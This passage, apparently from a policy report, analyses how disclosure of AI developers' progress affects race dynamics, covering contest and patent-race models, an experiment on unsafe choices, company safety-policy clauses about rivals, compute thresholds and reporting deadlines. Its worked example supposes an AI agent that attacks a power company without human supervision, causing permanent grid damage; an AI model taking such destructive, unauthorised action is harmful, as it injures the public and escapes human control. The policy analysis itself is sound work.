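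If the organiser announces progress immediately, a competitor that hears no announcement knows its rival hasn't succeeded either, and becomes less confident that the milestone is feasible. Suppose each of two competitors starts out 50% confident that it is feasible and, if it is, has a 50% chance of passing it within six months. After six months without success, a competitor who knows only about its own failure is 33% confident, while one who knows that both have failed is 20% confident and more likely to give up.

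The organiser can get better results from the same prize budget by announcing any progress on a fixed date instead of immediately, provided the final prize is large enough to keep the trailing competitor in the contest. Both competitors keep trying for longer, and if one has succeeded by that date, the other continues because of the announcement. Delayed disclosure also works better than complete silence when the second stage is very long and the competitors start with serious doubts.

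Near the end of a contest, when everyone knows that the goal is feasible, delay also helps because a competitor that learns its rival is ahead may quit. But a competitor that hears nothing for a long time grows steadily more worried that it has fallen behind, and eases off. Regular announcements reset that worry. Bimpikis and colleagues see something similar in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's algorithm. Although it had a live leaderboard, most teams posted their results close to the deadline for the yearly progress prize.

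Effort here may mean speed, as in Serena's result, so a safety regulator could not simply adopt this schedule. Discouraged contestants here also work less or leave, but a laggard in the AI race models may take more risks.

A known disclosure date can change firms' behaviour before anything is disclosed. Bloch and Markowitz (1996), in *Optimal Disclosure Delay in Multistage R-and-D Competition*, analyse a patent race in which firms disclose an intermediate product after a delay. In one of their four equilibrium patterns, the firms compete except when the disclosure date is close. In another, the firm that is behind stops investing until the leader's intermediate product is disclosed. These firms disclose a technology, whereas an AI transparency report may reveal little more than that a model exists.

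Firms often keep breakthroughs secret when no law requires disclosure. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that news of a breakthrough discourages a rival that hasn't made one but encourages a rival that has. A firm therefore reveals its success immediately only when research is hard enough that its rival will probably stay behind for a long time. When research is easy, neither firm reveals anything, and at intermediate difficulty, each would rather the other reveal first. Once one firm has revealed a breakthrough, the other keeps its own progress secret for good. Both firms expect to do better when they can choose whether to disclose than when disclosure is compulsory, so they have a reason to resist a reporting law whatever its effect on safety.

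Firms may also stop disclosing voluntarily as a race goes on. In the two-stage model in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), the two firms reveal an intermediate success only if it comes early, and after a certain time neither firm reveals one.

High stakes can have the same effect. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) shows that firms hide an intermediate breakthrough when the prize for winning is very large and the law strongly protects those who used a technology before someone else patented it. One reason is that a rival who learns of the breakthrough may abandon its own research and rush out a product using older technology. The result depends on patents and licences, so it applies only loosely to companies that keep their methods as trade secrets. If it holds for them too, they would be least willing to report progress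 voluntarily when they think winning matters most.

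## Whether developers act on news of a rival's progress

The race models assume that developers change their safety effort when they learn where a rival stands. Participants in laboratory experiments do react to their rivals, and AI companies say they do too. But most of the evidence concerns reactions to a rival's behavior or releases, and very little shows how developers respond to the exact size of a lead.

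### A race between players who see everything

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the most direct test, run in July 2026. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company racing against the other player's. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

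A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The three treatments differed only in the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who always chose Unsafe. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% treatment and 56% in each of the other two.

The rules made even a tiny lead valuable. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect only 7. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did could expect 99, because that player would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback. As in Armstrong's model, a small lead decided the contest, so the game can't show how people behave when luck matters more.

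After each round, players saw their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. This is public information in the race models' sense. No treatment hid, delayed or blurred any of it, so the experiment can't show whether players would have been more careful if they had known less.

The effect of being ahead or behind depended on what the players had just done. When both had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, so falling behind seems to have tempted careful players. The 26% estimate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with each step of lead raising the odds of another Unsafe move by roughly 20%. Some of those leaders were probably ahead because they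 kept choosing Unsafe.

Players reacted more consistently to their rival's conduct. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This fits models in which firms respond to each other over time better than static models, where only the gap matters.

The researchers had not planned these analyses. Their registered predictions failed, since players behaved the same at a maximum risk of 60% and 90%, and a test of each player's taste for risk didn't predict their choices. They also didn't assign leads at random. A player's position resulted from earlier moves by both sides, so its effect is hard to separate from the habits that produced it. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone.

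### Spending more or giving up

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, varied the starting positions. Some pairs began level, while others began with a leader and a follower, and both players always knew where they stood. Players invested most when they were tied, less when they led, and least when they were behind. Close races were the most intense, as the race models predict, but players who had fallen behind tended to hold back instead of investing more.

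The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Catching up in a patent race takes money that a follower will probably lose. In the AI race, the Unsafe option brought in money immediately and carried no risk unless the player went on to win or tie. A losing developer might therefore spend less on research and still skip safety tests, because skipping them costs little.

The size of the lead also matters in laboratory contests with a public leaderboard. Players who are behind search for improvements more than the leader does, but everyone searches less as the leading score rises. A rival who learned only that somebody was ahead would not know how far ahead, which it needs to know to decide whether to continue. However, these contests measure effort, and players cannot trade safety for speed.

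*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which participants act as governments and AI companies, and can lie and spy. The game's three lead facilitators recalled that companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally, and that stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common moves. If real companies behave like this, they may know more about a close rival than any public report reveals, and have good reason to doubt the report. But these are facilitators' recollections of people playing a part, with no comparison group, so they are better evidence of which strategies occur to people than of how often companies would use them.

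### Rivals in company safety policies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each include provisions about rivals in their policies on what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The companies can amend these policies themselves.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if a rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to back this up. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

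A less noticed passage in the same framework has no such conditions. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, using any public evidence of how those companies protect them. Information about rivals can therefore influence an ordinary release decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause that requires an announcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so the whole text may soon change.

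Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses similar reasoning for models that people could misuse. It says that if other public models are about as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also consider its protection against model theft adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. The clause doesn't require Google to announce that it has relied on a rival's weaknesses, or to remain stricter than the rival.

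Both companies can thus require less of themselves when a rival is careless. The strongest commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead requires extra caution when the company has a lead. It applies to "highly capable" models, which could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

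| Policy | What the company learns about rivals | Evidence it needs | What it may or must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One has a high-risk system with weaker safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | May lower its safeguards, within limits |
| Google | Similar public models have few safeguards | Its own assessment | May judge the added risk of release to be low |
| Anthropic, when ahead | None will soon have a highly capable model | Clear evidence | Must delay until it can make a strong safety case |
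| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | All those with such models can make strong safety cases | Strong evidence | Must match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic, when a rival has a better safeguard | It could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Must make a significant effort, but need not delay |

Suppose Anthropic is holding back a highly capable model because every competitor seems far behind, and a rival's new model then appears on the EU's public list. Anthropic can't tell from the list how good the model is, but it might reasonably stop believing that it has a significant lead, and the duty to delay would lapse. Vague news like this could remove a safeguard but would rarely create one, because Anthropic needs clear evidence for the commitment to begin, while a change of belief is enough to end it.

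Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that in many cases "we will not have enough information" to determine whether one of these situations applies. A rival that hides its progress can keep the commitment from taking effect, because Anthropic would lack clear evidence that it was alone. Better disclosure would help if it showed that rivals were far behind, but it would remove the obligation to wait if it showed that they were close, much as knowledge of a small gap raises risk in the static race models. Anthropic also remains free to pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

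To use their clauses, OpenAI and Google must know about a rival's safeguards, and a transparency report published at release could supply much of that information. Anthropic's commitment when ahead depends on what rivals will *soon* develop, so a report that arrives with the finished product comes too late. None of the clauses sets a numerical gap, so the companies must interpret "significant lead" and "comparable safeguards" themselves and decide how much a given piece of news matters.

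### Reactions to rivals' releases

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on the social network X that the competition was invigorating and that "we will pull up some releases". His post is good evidence that OpenAI intended to speed up. OpenAI launched its o3-mini model less than two weeks after R1 came out, but this is poor evidence that it did speed up, because Altman had announced before R1's release that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away.

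The evidence on testing comes mostly from leaks. The New York Times reported in January 2023, in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight*, that Google responded to ChatGPT by creating a fast track for reviews of whether its products were fair and ethical. An internal presentation described "recalibrating" how much risk the company would accept in releasing AI. If the report is accurate, a rival's success led Google to relax its checks, which is close to what the race models predict. But Google was responding to a hugely popular product that anyone could try, so the episode doesn't show how it would have responded to a brief mandatory notice about an unreleased model.

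The Financial Times made a similar claim about OpenAI in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). People familiar with the work told the newspaper that testers had only days to examine new models, down from months, and blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI gives a more benign reason for faster tests in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, where it writes that it can now improve models more often and has built automated evaluations to keep up. Both accounts could be true, because automation saves time and competition makes the saved time valuable. Neither identifies a rival's announcement that caused OpenAI to shorten a particular test.

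Anthropic has been unusually open about changing a safety commitment because of competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's original 2023 policy promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary from inside the company, says earlier versions had always allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

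No report about a specific rival seems to have prompted the change. The new policy describes a future in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, and adds that this "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected this situation, and general knowledge that rivals were strong and had no obligation to stop was enough for it to decide. More exact disclosure of rivals' capabilities might not have changed the decision, though credible evidence that they would also stop might have.

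Developers also slow down for reasons that have little to do with rivals. OpenAI's August 2026 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributes the company's decision to strengthen its safeguards to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model, might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattack ability. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. A race model that considers only the gap between competitors would not account for a company becoming more careful after learning something alarming about its own system.

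OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models and said the decision hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It also decided to publish how its perplexity scores had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so rivals that ran the same test could compare their progress with OpenAI's far more precisely than they could from a product launch. OpenAI hopes developers will use the measure to agree on when a model has reached a threshold, but a rival could also learn from the scores that it was only slightly behind.

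### When patent applications became public sooner

Patent law provides a much larger test, because Congress changed the date of disclosure for most American inventors at once. The US patent office used to publish an application only if it granted the patent, which often took years. It now publishes applications filed on or after 29 November 2000 after 18 months, even if it hasn't decided whether to grant the patent. Inventors can opt out if they don't seek protection in countries with a similar rule.

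*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions. Europe already published applications after 18 months, so the European patents show roughly what would have happened without the American reform. After the reform, other inventors cited the American patents sooner and more often, which suggests they were building on the work earlier.

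Duplication seems to have fallen. Very similar patents became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, as one would expect if inventors learned sooner that someone else had already invented the same thing. Loosely related patents became more alike, which suggests that ideas were spreading between neighbouring fields. The reform also appears to have encouraged investment. Its effect was largest in technologies where patents had taken longest to grant, and listed companies more exposed to such delays increased their research spending more, with one standard deviation of extra delay corresponding to a rise of about 4%.

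In *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, Kim and Valentine (2021) found that after the reform, innovation rose at companies whose rivals revealed more and fell at companies that revealed more themselves. This is some of the best evidence that companies act on what the law makes their rivals disclose, because it covers thousands of real decisions and a change in disclosure timing that no single company chose.

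The patent studies are much weaker evidence about how companies respond to a rival's lead. A rival who reads a patent application learns both that an invention exists and how it works, and the studies can't separate the two effects. A company might cite an application because the method is useful, regardless of how far ahead the inventor is. An AI transparency report can leave out the method, so it should produce less follow-on work and may also discourage rivals less. The studies also measure citations, spending and inventions, none of which shows whether anyone tested a product less carefully. Avoiding duplicated work is a clear benefit in most industries, but in an AI race it could help everyone reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

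## Threshold triggers and what a yes-or-no notice tells a rival

Unlike a patent application, a threshold notice gives rivals no method to copy. Whether they learn anything from it depends on where the threshold is set and what they already believed.

### Where each law draws the line

The 2024 US proposal and California's SB 53 both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same figure for New York. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk.

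| Rule | Line | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal | More than 10^26 operations | A training run |
| US proposal | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second | A computing cluster |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | A model, including later training |
| California SB 53 | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | A frontier developer and its affiliates |
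| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | A model |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | A model presumed to pose systemic risk |
| EU guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate language, images or video | A model likely to count as general-purpose |

Worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assume that Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second and that training achieves half that rate. On those assumptions, 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold in about 23 days and California's in almost eight months.

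The American cluster test corresponds to roughly 100,000 such chips. At half its maximum speed, a cluster of that size could finish a 10^26 training run in 23 days. A rival that learned of the cluster would know that its owner could soon train a model at this scale, or rent the machines to someone who could, but not whether anyone had done so. The test also depends on how a company connects its machines, so two smaller sites joined by slower links might each fall below the threshold.

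California also classifies frontier developers by revenue. Only "large" ones must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. A smaller company that has crossed the 10^26 computing threshold must publish little more than the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Rivals may therefore learn less about a highly capable model from a small company than about an ordinary model from a higher-revenue one.

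Illinois expressly includes development among its triggers, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. But the main disclosure duties in Illinois and California begin at deployment.

### What counts towards the total

SB 53 counts later training as well as the original run, so a company can cross California's compute threshold gradually. If it spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it has crossed the threshold, although neither stage would have done so alone. A rival that learns of the crossing can't conclude that the company has done a huge new training run, because the company may have kept improving an old model.

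The US proposal also defined training to include fine-tuning, but its trigger was a single "training run" above 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department did not specify whether companies had to add separate runs together. It did say in the Federal Register that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A company that counted this as one would halve its total.

The EU's rules are more detailed. A provider must generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the Commission allows some large exceptions.

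| Counts towards the EU total | Can be left out |
|---|---|
| All training that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-team tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Training a parent model for distillation |
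| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Experiments that only teach researchers how to train more efficiently |

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually larger, model. The exception for parent models could hide a lot. A company could spend 2 × 10^26 operations on a large model, keep it for research and use it to teach a smaller one. If training the smaller model and producing its private data took 8 × 10^24 operations, it would stay below the EU's line despite inheriting some of the larger model's ability.

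It is uncertain whether the larger model would trigger a notice. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the 虎嗅网 article treats this as a serious gap. The Commission also counts a model as having reached the market if its internal use is essential to a product or service for others. A model that only helps researchers build its successor might not meet that test.

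Providers report their compute to the Commission to two significant figures, but the estimate only needs to be accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports 2.3 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. A provider could also estimate in good faith that it had used 9 × 10^24, and send no notice, when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25.

Companies that modify other developers' models may also have to notify the Commission. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original model counts as posing systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the company must notify the Commission. For these models, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute. A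 new name on the EU's public list may therefore belong to a company that has never trained a frontier model from scratch. The Commission expected few modifications to be this large in 2025.

### Contesting the EU presumption

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must still notify the Commission and send its arguments with the notice. The arguments should include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, its number of parameters and how they trained it. A company that contests the classification therefore has to give officials much more sensitive information than the notice itself requires, even though the classification reveals little.

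The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better chance than one at 9 × 10^25. It does not accept safety measures as a rebuttal, because in its view a model with good safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep managing.

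The provider must meet all its duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends a draft decision and gives the provider a chance to respond. If it accepts them, the duties end when it tells the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The European Commission may also designate a model that is below the compute threshold, using criteria such as test results, number of users and access to tools. A rival that saw such a model on the public list would learn that officials considered it equivalent to the most advanced models despite its modest compute, which is more than it would learn from an ordinary threshold crossing. A large model's absence from the list is harder to interpret, because the provider may have won its argument, the model may have used less compute than outsiders thought, or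 the Commission may not have updated the list.

### Measuring what a crossing reveals

In information theory, if a rival thought there was a probability p that a developer had crossed a threshold, a yes gives the rival −log₂(p) bits of information and a no gives −log₂(1 − p) bits. Before seeing the answer, the rival can expect to learn the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

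| Rival's estimate that the developer has crossed | Average information | If it has crossed | If it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 4.3 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.32 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.07 bits | 4.3 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits | 6.6 bits |

On average, a rival learns most from a yes-or-no notice when it thinks the developer is as likely as not to have crossed the threshold. If the rival is already 95% sure that the developer has crossed, it can expect only 0.29 bits from the notice, and most of that comes from the unlikely case in which the answer is no. A yes gives the rival only 0.07 bits, because it already expected the crossing.

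This calculation assumes that a rival can treat silence as a no. If developers can delay a notice, or officials can delay publishing it, silence is much weaker evidence.

When the Commerce Department proposed its rule in September 2024, it wrote that its threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". A rival might then have put the chance that a given competitor had crossed it at only 5%, so a notice would have given the rival more than 4 bits of information. But the notices would have been confidential. The department revealed only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. It may have known the number more exactly, because it had surveyed these companies months earlier.

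### How many models have crossed

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk, and that training a model at the 10^25 threshold cost tens of millions of euros. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least that much computing. Its list, which stops in mid-2025, includes models from 12 developers, among them the oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral. Another 22 models probably fall below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't confidently rule them out.

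Only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26 on the list. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 likely.

Most developers don't publish their compute, so outsiders often have to estimate it from a model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus using this method is 1.6 × 10^25, so the model could be above or below the EU's threshold. A notice would tell rivals which, but few would care by now about a model from early 2024.

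The figures for later years are mainly forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The group of developers that interests the Commission has grown. In August 2026 the Commission sent requests for information, reportedly about systemic risk, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, according to 虎嗅网. Some of these providers may not have a model above 10^25.

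Rivals now learn little from a notice that a leading company's model has crossed the EU's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with about twice that much compute. If a rival is already 99% sure that OpenAI's next model will cross the threshold, the notice gives it about 0.01 bits of information. It would learn far more from a notice about a company that it hadn't thought capable of training on this scale.

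Crossing 10^26 operations reveals more, partly because outsiders have been so wrong about who has done it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, some considerably less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, also reports his view that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. A rival that was 90% sure a particular Claude model was above the line would have gained 3.3 bits of information from learning that it was below.

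The disclosure also shows that a rival can't infer from the existence of a public report in California that a model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models above that threshold, but a company can publish similar documents about its other models too.

### Compute as a measure of capability

McCandlish said that some of the Claude models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. The figures therefore can't be low just because Anthropic left out the later stages.

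Compute is still a useful guide to capability when models differ greatly in how much they used. A model trained with a hundred times more compute than another of the same age will usually be much better, and Epoch AI can estimate compute from test scores only because the two are related. Among leading developers, though, the differences in compute are much smaller, and better methods can easily outweigh them. To allow for this, Epoch AI compares models only with others at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from its scores because newer methods would have made the result too high.

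A compute notice is therefore least reliable as a guide to capability when rivals are close, which is when knowing a rival's position is most dangerous in the static race models. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's new model is better than its own, and that 80% of better models would have crossed the compute threshold, compared with 20% of the others. News of a crossing raises its estimate from 50% to 80%. The company learns a full bit about compute from the notice, but on average only 0.28 bits about who is ahead. If the proportions were 60% and 40%, it would learn only 0.03 bits about who is ahead.

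A company that buys access to a Claude model, finds it excellent and then learns that it took less than 10^26 operations to train has good evidence that Anthropic trains efficiently, which it wouldn't get from learning that the model had crossed the threshold. McCandlish acknowledged that revealing the figures was a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important to keep them secret. Within hours of backslashN's post, a commenter guessed that Mythos and Fable were above the threshold and several versions of Opus were below it.

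Based on its forecasts, Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to deal with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic's figures suggest lowering it instead. Since June, the company has proposed that American rules for large developers use 10^25, because a threshold of 10^26 misses capable models. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This is partly a guess, because Anthropic can't see its rivals' compute, but a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem when the rule it wants would cover more of its own models.

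A lower threshold would also make each public notice less informative to rivals, because nearly every serious competitor would exceed it. Legislators could use it to decide which companies must report confidentially to officials, without revealing much about who is ahead. The EU's threshold now works roughly this way for the leading companies, and the Commission can change it or add benchmarks as technology improves.

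### Announcing a dangerous capability

SB 53 requires large developers to define their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company may announce before release that a model has, or might have, reached such a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyberattack ability.

Rivals can learn much more from an announcement like this than from a compute notice. They learn which ability has improved and that current methods can probably produce it, which can encourage a doubtful competitor, as in the contest model by Bimpikis and colleagues. A notice that a developer has crossed a compute threshold offers little such encouragement, because any company can cross it by spending enough money, whether or not the model turns out well.

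Capability announcements are harder to compare than claims about compute, which use a common unit and which an inspector could check against hardware records. One company's "critical" level may be another's "high", and two companies with the same definition may use tests of different difficulty. OpenAI announced only that Astra *might* have reached its threshold, so the model could be just below it or well past it.

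Developers have more freedom to shape an announcement about capability. A company that wants to impress investors might announce a result early, while one that fears regulation might delay the test. California prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models, but exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. This leaves companies considerable room to judge whether a model has reached a level they defined themselves.

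### A threshold notice in the Armstrong model

Armstrong and colleagues didn't consider a yes-or-no notice, but their formula for private information shows its effect in at least one case. In the earlier example of two teams with full enmity (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2 (µ = 2), the risk without a notice is 1/3.

Now suppose that a public notice reveals which teams have passed a capability of 1 before they choose their precautions. In half of all races, both teams are on the same side of that threshold, so each knows its rival's capability to within a range of width 1. Only differences in capability affect who wins, so the teams are playing the private-information game with µ = 1. Each team's safety is half its distance above the bottom of the range. The stronger team is on average two-thirds of the way up, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3.

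This happens in half of all races, so it contributes 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 to the overall risk, which already equals the total risk when there is no notice.

In the other half, one team has passed the line and the other has not. These mixed races add further risk, because if every winner took full precautions, a team just below the line could overtake one just above it by cutting its safety slightly, and at full enmity it would lose nothing by trying. The overall risk with a notice is therefore higher than 1/3, and here the notice is riskier than no notice.

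When both teams are on the same side of the threshold, a notice adds danger only if both have passed it. Teams that are both below it stay exactly as careful as before, because the weakest rival each could face still has a capability of 0. If both are above it, the weakest possible rival has a capability of 1, so each team cuts its safety by half a point, and the average risk for these pairs rises from 1/6 to 2/3. For the earlier pair with capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7, a notice raises the leader's risk from 10% with private information to 60%, compared with 90% when both know the gap.

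In this model, the notice adds risk wherever the line falls within the range of possible capabilities. If a fraction a of the range lies below the line and b = 1 − a above it, races with both teams on the same side contribute a²(1 − 2a/3) + b²(1 − 2b/3) to the total risk. This sum always equals 1/3, which is the risk without a notice, so the mixed races push the total above it. When the line is close to either end of the range, as when almost everyone has passed it, mixed races are rare, so the notice reveals little and can add little risk.

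The range of capabilities matters much more. At µ = 10, with the line at 5, races with both teams on the same side contribute 2.7% to the risk, already about twice the 1.3% total without a notice. At µ = 1, with the line in the middle, they contribute 42%, compared with a 67% total without a notice, so whether the notice raises the risk depends on how dangerous races are when the teams are on opposite sides. Lower enmity can also make the result depend on those races. The notice is clearly harmful only where rivals badly want to beat each other and differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners.

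The calculation also assumes that the stronger performer always wins. With more luck in the race, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two teams that found themselves on the same side of the threshold would have less reason to cut their precautions. The notice here is about capability, and one about compute would leave each team less sure of its rival's strength, which would probably weaken the effect.

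Both teams also choose their precautions only once. If companies had instead agreed to a compute limit, a prompt notice would reveal a breach and let the others respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this makes restraint possible. But the agreement would restrain companies only if they couldn't make the same progress below the limit. backslashN raises this worry about Anthropic's figures, which seem bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

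## When reports are due: during development, at deployment or after an incident

A company must report any model that meets a rule's threshold, and it can wait until the rule's deadline to do so. Deadlines for the same model can fall more than 16 months apart under different rules.

The company in the opening example finished training in March and put its model on sale in December. Suppose it had decided the previous June to use 3 × 10^26 operations for training, which ran at a steady pace from 1 December to mid-March. The company is a large developer under California's law and has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. On 10 January, six weeks after release, it discovers that an AI agent built on the model has attacked a power company without human supervision. The attack permanently disabled part of the grid and did more than $1 billion of damage.

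| Date | Event | US proposal of 2024 | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, June | The company plans the model | Notice by 15 July | Possibly a notice, within two weeks | Nothing due |
| Year 1, 1 December | Training starts | Notice every quarter | Notice by 18 December at the latest | Nothing due |
| Year 2, mid-March | Staff start using the model | Notice every quarter | No new report on this model | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
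| Year 2, October | Outside testers get access | Notice every quarter | No new report on this model | Nothing extra due |
| Year 2, 1 December | Release | Notice every quarter | Full report to the AI Office | Public transparency report |
| Year 3, 10 January | The company discovers the attack | No incident rule | Report by 12 January | Report by 25 January, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

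New York's RAISE Act would add an incident report by 13 January, because it gives developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers.

### Before and during training

The US proposal would have required the earliest report. Companies would have emailed the Commerce Department by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any large training run planned for the next six months. The July email would have covered plans up to 15 January, so officials would have known about the December run four and a half months before it began.

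The department would then have sent detailed questions. Under the proposal in the Federal Register, the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an unfinished filing and seven days to clarify an answer. The proposal set no deadline for sending the questions, so officials might not have had the details before training started.

Under the quarterly schedule, a company could also have finished a training run before officials heard of it, even if they already knew about the cluster it used. A company that decided on a run on 16 October and started it a week later would not have had to report it until 15 January. Even at half its maximum speed, a cluster just large enough to trigger the proposal's hardware test could do 10^26 operations in about 23 days.

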